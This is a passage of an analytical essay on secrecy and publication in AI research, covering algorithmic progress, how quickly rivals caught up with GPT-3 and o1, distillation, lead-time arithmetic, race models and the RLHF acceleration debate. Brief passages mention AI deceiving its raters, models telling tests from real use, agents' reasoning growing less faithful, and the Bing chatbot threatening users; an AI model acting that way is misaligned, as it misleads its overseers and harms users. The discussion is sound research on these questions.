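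Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose and test hypotheses. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. This fell short of an invention like the transformer, because humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

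Anthropic argued that labs seldom need to invent anything like the transformer, because such ideas arrive years apart and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, a company can now get much of what the earlier studies count as ideas by paying for computing time, though the result would still appear in a regression as better methods.

How much AI has sped up research is still in dispute. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), by then at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

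METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli thought this gave AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. He used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

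software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counted the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

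*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series that began in 2024, suggests that AI-run research probably isn't the main cause of faster progress at AI companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning about a year later. If that is right, one idea explains most of the speedup that others attribute to AI-run research.

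### What a secret is worth

An improvement of threefold a year sounds as though it should make a lab's ideas extremely valuable, but no single lab finds all of them. If ten labs each contributed a tenth of the yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, one lab's ideas for the year would amount to a compute multiplier of

3^(1/10) ≈ 1.12

A rival planning a $1 billion training run would have to spend about $120 million more to make up for not having these ideas, or about $200 million more at the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Although these sums are large, the advantage is small, and publishing such ideas probably won't change which lab is ahead.

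The results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this average is misleading. Most ideas yield less than a twofold gain, but a rare few yield gains in the hundreds. A lab can't be sure which kind it has, because the gain from the best ideas keeps growing after publication as training runs get larger. The richest competitor also gains the most. This is a good reason to withhold a promising new design from a powerful rival, but not from a lone hacker, who could use it only at a small scale, where it helps much less.

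Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest a different worry about small developers. Among the major companies, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally. At the frontier, the same methods mattered much less than compute. This evidence suggests that keeping efficiency ideas secret does more to stop others from reproducing last year's abilities with little compute than to protect a lab's own lead.

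If Kaplan is right about more recent models, secrets matter at the frontier too, and the cost of a training run offers much less protection than EleutherAI hoped. Many companies and governments could find $140 million, so they lack either the method or enough compute to find it. backslashN noticed that this is a problem for Plan A, a proposal for international AI governance. As he described it, the plan would let researchers publish algorithmic progress safely because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier training needs fewer chips than the inspectors expected, someone could use the published methods on an unmonitored cluster.

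Individual secrets are less valuable to a developer that has enough computers and a model that is good at research, because the model can look for the same ideas. The weights of such a model are also more valuable. Aschenbrenner saw little danger in someone stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe, but GPT-4 could not do much research. Someone who stole a model that can, and had the chips to run its experiments, could use it to look for the recipe.

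## How long withheld ideas stay secret and what the delay is worth

Withholding an idea usually only delays competitors. They can find the idea themselves, hire someone who knows it, or learn from the products that use it.

The best-documented delay is the time it took other developers to catch up with GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents Ben Cottier's 2022 study of the history of GPT-3 and eight similar language models. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted about 30 experts, but most of the figures are his own estimates. He warned that many of his conclusions relied on argument and intuition, that his ranges often spanned a factor of ten, and that all his cases came from one narrow field.

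### Catching up with GPT-3

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Announced | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (a guess) | May 2020 | Access through an API |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | A paper |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 (a guess) | April 2022 | A paper |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Weights, for approved researchers |
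| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Weights, for anyone |

DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but it didn't tell the public for another year. Nobody released the weights of a comparable model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, just close enough to meet Cottier's standard for a replication. He found no case of anyone stealing or leaking such a model. OpenAI therefore kept GPT-3's secrets from its strongest competitor for seven months, and from researchers who needed somebody else to pay for the training for about two years.

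Waiting also made replicating GPT-3 cheaper. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with the difference due mostly to Meta's newer chips.

The developers of all nine models published the architecture and settings. Cottier estimated that published settings save someone replicating such a model 8% of the total compute cost, or about $440,000 for a project like Meta's. He was 90% sure that the saving was between 1% and 20%. He estimated in one place that the settings saved EleutherAI two weeks, and in another that they saved it a month.

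The developers of five of the models, including GPT-3, kept their training code private. Cottier thought the lack of published code delayed EleutherAI's volunteers by two months but Meta's engineers by only two weeks. Hiding code seems to delay an AI lab's corporate competitors least.

He also tried to estimate what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws. His answer was that another developer would have found one or the other in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. To get there, he first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people expected. The trend in training compute suggested 25 months. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually large projects suggested two months, and a remark by a researcher suggested 12. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

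0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the figure to six months, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. This is a reasonable way to guess, but the inputs differ so much that another careful person could easily have estimated three months or a year.

Labs sometimes delayed publishing finished results. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying the paper was something the company could do about the risks of AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Four months would be a significant delay, though, if the nearest competitor would have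 needed only six. The same employee described the wait as nerve-racking, because another lab might have published first. Cottier doubted that labs were always in as close a race to publish as they thought, and he knew of no comparable model announced in the year after GPT-3.

According to Cottier, labs' incentives to publish include attracting researchers, funding and users, gaining prestige, following the field's norms, benefiting society, and influencing AI development before someone else publishes the same thing. The reasons he gave for not publishing were protecting a commercial or research advantage, preventing misuse, avoiding regulators' attention, and not making further risky advances easier. Only the last reason depends much on what a lab thinks drives progress. Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less in future, and OpenAI withheld nearly everything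 about GPT-4 a few months later.

### Scale was an idea too

Cottier's central finding was that Google and DeepMind had everything they needed to build a model like GPT-3 except the knowledge that it would be worthwhile. Turc told him that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but might not have made it a priority.

The belief that scale works was itself a valuable idea, and for a time OpenAI was unusual in acting on it. Companies that already had the compute learned from the GPT-3 paper what to do with it. This weakens the argument that labs lose little by publishing ideas because scale matters more.

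OpenAI seems to have understood some of this. It wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and didn't publish its usual blog post. Public interest stayed low for about seven weeks, until early users of the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that helped others develop similar models sooner, ahead of donated computing time and free software. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access instead, but that access let customers show publicly that scaling had worked.

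Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, again with an interval of one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of this was due to the paper, the excitement or inside knowledge. DeepMind had a head start on Google. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models for safety research soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to scaling and took 18 months to pass GPT-3, though it could have afforded to much earlier.

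### The same thing happens with reasoning models

OpenAI kept o1's weights, training algorithm and raw reasoning secret, but competitors learned from its September 2024 announcement that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November and released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1.

R1 beat o1 on five of the 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called the two models' reasoning "somewhat comparable" and noted that DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers.

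DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1. The company gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. It rewarded the model for correct answers and largely left it to discover how to reason its way to them. An early version trained this way improved from 15.6% to 71% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam. DeepSeek then added more training stages to make the reasoning easier to read and the model more generally useful. The paper also described two approaches that hadn't worked, which could save other labs months of trying them. DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

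Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that the lab had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is good evidence of rediscovery, because Chen knew what OpenAI had done, and calling R1 a copy would have flattered his company more.

The secret lasted four months from when OpenAI announced that it had one. OpenAI must have been working on the method for some time before that, when competitors had less reason to look for it. DeepSeek also followed unusually quickly. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic did not get the same benefit from reinforcement learning until about a year after OpenAI did, although it could read DeepSeek's paper for most of that time. Amodei thought R1 had been cheap to develop because companies had only just begun spending money on this kind of training. An idea whose benefit shows up only in a very expensive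 experiment might stay secret for longer.

### Copying a model's answers

In the same week as Chen's congratulations, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reported that OpenAI claimed to have proof. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. LeCun, who was still at Meta, thought DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that the web pages they trained on contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

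DeepSeek could have both copied some answers from OpenAI's models and rediscovered the method behind o1. Copied answers might have improved the language model that R1 was built on. They are a less likely explanation of R1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, the most useful part to copy.

DeepSeek's experiments give some idea of how useful that hidden text was. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on text that R1 had generated, and the small model did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests, including AIME 2024. A developer with enough examples of good reasoning can evidently skip much of the work of training a model to reason. Hiding o1's reasoning probably prevented this kind of copying for a few months, until anyone could get similar text from R1.

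Sacks expected American companies to take steps against distillation. They can limit how much text each customer gets or show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The only complete protection is to keep the model for internal use, but then the lab earns nothing from selling it.

### When staff move between labs

Bostrom observed in 2017 that ideas spread through staff and interns who move between labs, as well as through published papers. Now that labs publish less, these moves matter more. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reported that people at top labs tend to think secrecy has no effect on AI progress. They commonly told him that researchers change employers so quickly that labs might as well publish. This is easy to believe, because more than a third of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to Anthropic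 or OpenAI.

Hassabis disagreed when Albergotti interviewed him that January. He thought the retreat from open research was holding AI back, along with shortages of parts such as memory chips. He called it "a shame" that commercial pressure made companies share less openly, though he found it understandable. But he also said "it may be a good thing" that AI isn't advancing faster, because people have a lot to sort out before AGI arrives. His own company delays some papers by six months, so he had a reason to present the slowdown favorably. He didn't say how large he thought the slowdown was.

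Both sides could be right if ideas travel mainly among the labs that hire from one another. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic brings some knowledge along, but a university that can't match either salary learns nothing. Secrecy would then do little to help one leading lab stay ahead of another, but it would slow the whole field by slowing everyone who used to contribute from outside, which might be enough for a lab that wants to delay AGI.

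Ideas also spread more slowly and less completely when employees change companies than when they are published. Thousands of people can read a paper on the day it comes out, while an employee who leaves may know only part of the training recipe, especially at a company that restricts what its employees know, as Anthropic does.

### How large a lead a secret gives

Suppose two labs are level until one of them finds an idea with a compute multiplier of m and keeps it secret. The other lab's effective compute grows g-fold a year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. It reaches the first lab's present level when g^t = m, which means that

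lead in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, then g is 12. An idea that doubles efficiency gives a lead of

ln(2) / ln(12) ≈ 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months

The lead is longer if the field moves slowly or the idea is very good. In the last column below, efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold.

| Compute multiplier | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 12 | Lead if g = 24 |
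|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 0.9 months | 0.7 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 11 months | 8.7 months |

This calculation assumes that the labs have equal budgets and grow at the same steady rate, that the idea works equally well at every scale, and that only effective compute matters. It also assumes that the second lab has no secrets of its own. If that lab has an equally good one, neither lab is ahead.

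The size of a lead is separate from how long it lasts. While the idea stays secret, the first lab remains 3.3 months ahead, because both labs keep growing. After the second lab discovers the idea, the lead lasts only until that lab puts it to use. Bostrom pointed out that this delay can give an inventor a short monopoly even on a published idea. If rediscovery takes six months, as Cottier guessed for GPT-3, the lab that doubled its efficiency will be 3.3 months ahead for half a year. By the end of an embargo as long as DeepMind's, its best competitors might have nothing left to learn from the paper.

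A lab can prolong its lead by finding new secrets as old ones get out. Suppose its private ideas improve its efficiency 1.5-fold a year and each stays secret for six months. The lab then always holds six months' worth of secrets, which together multiply its efficiency by about 1.2 (the square root of 1.5) and put it about one month ahead. If each secret lasts two years, the multiplier is 2.25 and the lead is nearly four months. On these assumptions, doubling how long secrets last doubles the lead.

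These leads are shorter than those writers on safety have asked for. When g is 12, the six-month lead in Bostrom's example requires a multiplier of about 3.5, and the full year that Yudkowsky wanted requires 12. Bostrom also considered a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If that slowdown is treated as a hundredfold loss of effective compute, the developer would need a lead of about 22 months to avoid falling behind. Most of the secrets Amodei has described are far too small to provide these leads, so a lab would have to combine many of them or have far more compute as well.

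### When a lead makes developers more careful

A developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind, but it may prefer to get even further ahead. Bostrom thought openness was dangerous mainly because it removes the option of slowing down, since at least one of the many teams near the front would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. He was less worried that openness would make AI arrive sooner, because he expected a small increase in openness to have only a modest effect on speed.

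*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models when the leader in a technology race would choose to be careful. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety means worse performance in the race. The winner uses the technology successfully with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival does, where η measures enmity, or how much a state minds the other one winning. Both states get 0 if there is a disaster.

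The simplest version is a race in which each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins. If the leader's capability exceeds the other state's by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ / η, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.9. With a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Doubling the gap to 0.6 cuts that chance to 33%, and a gap of 0.9 removes it. Reducing enmity to 0.5 while the gap stays at 0.3 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 40%.

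The better performer doesn't always win in practice, so Emery-Xu and colleagues included luck in their model. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, and both states stay careful even if the race is close. In a shorter account of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggested that this could explain why leading AI labs published their results and still invested heavily in safety.

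According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck matters most when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and least when they are improving a technology they already understand. AI research resembles the first case on the insight view and the second on the scale view. If a lab can predict from a scaling law how much extra compute will improve performance, it has more to gain by diverting some of that compute from safety. If the scale view is right, a close race is therefore more dangerous and a lead gained through secrecy does more good.

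A lab can also hide how capable its AI is, which has different effects from hiding its methods. In the model, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless luck matters little and enmity is high. States tend to relax when they discover a wide gap, but cut corners when they discover they are nearly level. Secrecy can make a race worse when it leads a state to overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, when it had 40 itself.

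In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of its training progress without explaining the methods behind it. Under the model, publishing the curves would calm the race if they revealed a large gap or if luck still mattered a lot. It would make the race more dangerous if the two companies were level, disliked the idea of losing to each other, and could predict what they would gain by hurrying.

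The effect of secrecy on safety also depends on what the developer that is behind chooses to do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states start using a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't take this risk unless it catches up, so keeping it behind is safer. But in their review of earlier models, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap can increase the risk when hostility is high. A government that can't bear to lose may gamble on an unsafe system because it has no hope of winning with a safe one. Secrecy might therefore make a moderately hostile competitor safer but a very hostile one more dangerous, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of buying time by keeping methods from China.

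A lead also does less good if the loser can cause a disaster too. This is probably the more realistic assumption for AI, since a lab in second place still trains and releases its own models. Emery-Xu and colleagues found two opposing effects. Each state is tempted to leave caution to the other, much as countries leave it to others to cut carbon emissions. But a less capable state also has a reason to be more careful, because its choices now matter even if it loses. The first effect is stronger, so the risk of disaster rises. They suggested giving safety knowledge to the leader, so that caution would slow it down less. They also warned against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs. Nobody knows how to measure a lab's enmity toward its rivals, or how much success in AI research still depends on luck.

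Even a careful leader could misuse a long lead in other ways. Bostrom noted that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and Altman originally made the same argument for OpenAI. People who trust the leading lab's engineering but not its intentions might therefore prefer a closer race.

The model fits Anthropic's decisions about Claude fairly well, since the company held Claude back in 2022 and released it once competitors had narrowed the gap. But the model leaves out Anthropic's need for money.

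## Whether safety research can be published without speeding up capabilities

Anthropic keeps most of its capabilities research private and publishes its safety research, and OpenAI predicted a similar division in its 2018 Charter. Such a policy works only if safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. MIRI began keeping its research private by default partly because it feared that alignment ideas would speed up capabilities. The best test case so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers published in 2017 as a step towards safe AI and OpenAI used five years later to make ChatGPT.

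### Training from human feedback

It is hard to define a helpful answer in code, but a person can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare pairs of outputs from a model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts the choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

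P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives A about 88%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs that get high scores. People have to judge only a few thousand pairs, because the reward model can score as many outputs as the training needs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, estimated that 5,000 judgments would take about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

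Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, recalled its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train with. He expected RLHF to run into trouble eventually, since a capable AI might do things that only look good to the people rating it. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would take an interest in fixing it.

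OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and part of the team then adapted the method for products. The result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the two main training runs for the largest version took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself:

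(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI concluded in the InstructGPT paper that, for its customers' requests, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models. That finding would interest even a competitor who didn't care about safety. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data.

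### Christiano's defence

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano still thought the work on RLHF had been worthwhile. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have solved the basic ones. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients as RLHF. He also thought people would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

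He gave two main reasons for thinking it had done little harm. One was that RLHF didn't yet matter much commercially. Developers could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money. The other was that holding it back would have created an "overhang" of unused ability in existing models. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out.

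In a footnote, Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

### A few days or a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as investing an extra $10 billion in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and better than the public expected.

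Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. He had credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be four to eight weeks. That is roughly ten times Christiano's "few days", but Christiano was estimating only his own contribution and allowing for the chance that someone else would have done the work.

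Two OpenAI models provide some evidence of how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, and several people who used both agreed. But this comparison understates the benefit of RLHF, since text-davinci-002 also depended on people rating a model's answers.

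Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was better evidence. In early 2023 it insulted and threatened some of its users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, he argued, RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Bing is weak evidence for either side because the claim about its training was a guess. But Habryka had a good point about what to measure, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, which a comparison of average quality can miss.

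Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, made a broader objection. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly addressed how much RLHF would hasten dangerous systems. He argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI even when it succeeds, because it makes AI more attractive to investors and more acceptable to governments. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, added that the main danger is the power superintelligent AI would give its users, whether or not the AI itself gets out of control. On that view, an obedient AI may be no safer for the world, and most of the benefit Christiano weighed against the acceleration disappears.

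Much of this dispute is about doing the research rather than publishing it. OpenAI could have kept RLHF secret and still released ChatGPT. Publication gave other companies the method years before ChatGPT, but few did much with it. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022 but didn't release it. The papers seem to have spurred competitors less than the product did. Similarly, Google did little with published work on scaling until GPT-3 had shown the results.

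### Whether a small push compounds

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture, which had its own strict secrecy rules, criticized Christiano's reasoning. It argued that useful ideas can go unnoticed for years, so nobody should assume that others are about to find them. If every alignment researcher used that assumption as an excuse, their small accelerations would add up. Conjecture also argued that progress compounds, so a small acceleration early on could bring a catastrophe much closer.

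A safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that compounding doesn't have this effect if progress is exponential. Suppose capability C grows at a rate k, so that

dC/dt = kC

An idea that raises C by a fraction x brings every later milestone forward by

ln(1 + x) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 1% improvement saves about five days, whether it comes ten years before AGI or one year before. The time saved stays the same even though, as Conjecture said, the gap in capability keeps widening.

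Conjecture would be right if progress were faster than exponential, as it might be once AI does much of the research. In the simplest such model, capability C grows at a rate of kC², where k is a constant, and becomes infinite after a time 1/(kC). A 1% improvement in capability then removes about 1% of the time remaining, which is five weeks if AGI is ten years away and under four days if it is one year away. Early safety papers would then have done more harm than later ones, though most of them probably improved capability by less than 1%. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which curve AI follows. Conjecture called its graph an illustration and declined to put numbers on it.

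### Telling people what models can do

Later in 2023, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) for publishing results from tests of whether language models could act as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, was running such tests, and Christiano headed its parent organisation. Some people worried that publishing the results would attract investment or show developers how to build better agents, but he favoured sharing them, including incidental details of how the agents worked.

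Christiano's more important premise was that understanding capabilities is valuable. A developer that underestimates its model will take too few precautions, and might not realise, for example, that the model can distinguish a test from the real world. Governments also respond to demonstrated AI capabilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and guessed that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any acceleration. People inside the labs already know roughly what their models can do, so the information mostly helps people outside them.

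The other premise was that faster progress on agents is roughly neutral. He reasoned that if companies neglected agents now, they would catch up in a rush later. Speeding up AI by a day now would therefore give back about half a day later, when each day would be about twice as useful for safety work:

0.5 × 2 = 1

The half-day gained makes up for the day lost because each day gained counts as two days lost. But Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the time gained from 0 to 0.9 days, so the return on each day lost could be anywhere from nothing to the equivalent of 1.8 days. He also thought agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because they imitate human reasoning and work in steps that people can read. He expected training an agent on the final results of whole tasks to add little.

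Habryka accepted the first premise but rejected the second. He thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but that companies would soon train agents by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, and that the agents' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what they were doing. Another commenter agreed with the first premise and thought it was enough to justify a good deal of sharing, but was much more uncertain than Christiano about the second. Christiano agreed that either premise would be enough.

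Christiano's case benefits from having separate premises, because later developments have weakened the second. Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning of o1 and R1. Their reasoning was still readable text, as he had hoped, but it was no longer mainly an imitation of human reasoning.

ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano wanted. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that August, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. It reported how many agents had completed each task. This made it harder to compare different companies' models, which addressed a worry that labs would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities.

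### A survey on funding capability tests

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in practice. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits were greater. In September 2023, before going ahead, she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm, because a single funder who misjudges a risk can impose it on everyone.

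Of the 30 people who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. However, 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was that they were torn.

One critic objected that Cotra had selected the respondents herself, that the survey wasn't anonymous, and that she had a lot of influence over funding in their field. The objection is fair, because someone hoping for a grant might hesitate to call her project harmful. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

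Habryka leaned positive on the funding but would have objected to a $5 million training run to produce better agents for testing. He was more comfortable with projects costing less than about $1 million. Soares, of MIRI, had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought tests might give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found something dangerous. He doubted that the information would be useful, which is a weakness in Christiano's argument that has little to do with acceleration.

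### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers hope to catch deception or other faults that a model's answers don't reveal. But someone who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one. Habryka told Cotra he was less sure about general interpretability research than about her tests, though he still guessed it was worth doing. Other alignment researchers have raised the same concern without asking anyone to stop, and one suggested weighing each result separately before publishing it.

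Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic's interpretability research had gone four years without commercial value. This is some evidence that the early papers revealed little that competitors could use, because Anthropic knew the research better than anyone and had every reason to profit from it. But he added that such value was starting to appear "a little bit in the distance", so those four years may be weak evidence about later papers. As the methods get good enough to find and fix real faults, they become more useful for improving a product.

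A safety result can also do harm without making any model more capable. If a researcher solves part of the alignment problem and several companies mistake it for a complete solution, they might go ahead with a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. This is a reason to explain a method's limits very clearly, or to delay publication if the companies are unlikely to listen.

### Who a publication helps

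In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed deciding what to publish more systematically, by asking whether a publication would help people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. The answer depends on whether each group would have had the knowledge anyway, whether each can use it, and whether a good defence exists and can spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a company can fix it in weeks and send the fix to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research would help defenders less often. For example, a program that imitates a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which a software update can't fix.

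The people who gain most from a publication are those who can use an idea but not discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe placed in a "Goldilocks zone". They rejected the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing, and argued that a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. Their argument is close to Conjecture's complaint about Christiano, though they did account for the chance that a harmful user would make the discovery independently.

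The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, but an appendix suggests that it could also cover people who use a technology carelessly. It can therefore be applied to the InstructGPT paper, with careless AI companies in place of attackers. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot had good reason to look for something like RLHF, so it would probably have found it eventually. To use the paper, it needed a large language model and money to pay raters. The Goldilocks zone in 2022 therefore contained rich companies that had such a model but no good way to control its behavior. A fraudster without a model gained nothing directly, but the method would work just as well for anyone who had a model and used raters who rewarded convincing lies.

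Publishing RLHF has an unusually strong defensive benefit, because RLHF repairs the technology itself. It makes a model less likely to insult people or help with crimes, and companies adopt it willingly because customers like the result. But it can't repair faults that raters don't notice, and Christiano worried most about those. Publishing was probably right when judged by the ordinary harms of chatbots. Its effect on the risk of a race, Habryka's main concern, is harder to judge, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left the wider effects of spreading a technology out of their framework.

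RLHF is also a difficult case because it made the product so much better. By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes improving a model's behaviour by adding artificial text to its ordinary training data, which needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Labs can publish such results with few worries, because a rival who copies the method gains little beyond a better-behaved model. The paper points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is simple to use and barely reduces performance. RLHF still spread more easily, because companies wanted it for commercial reasons.

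### What the insight and scale views predict

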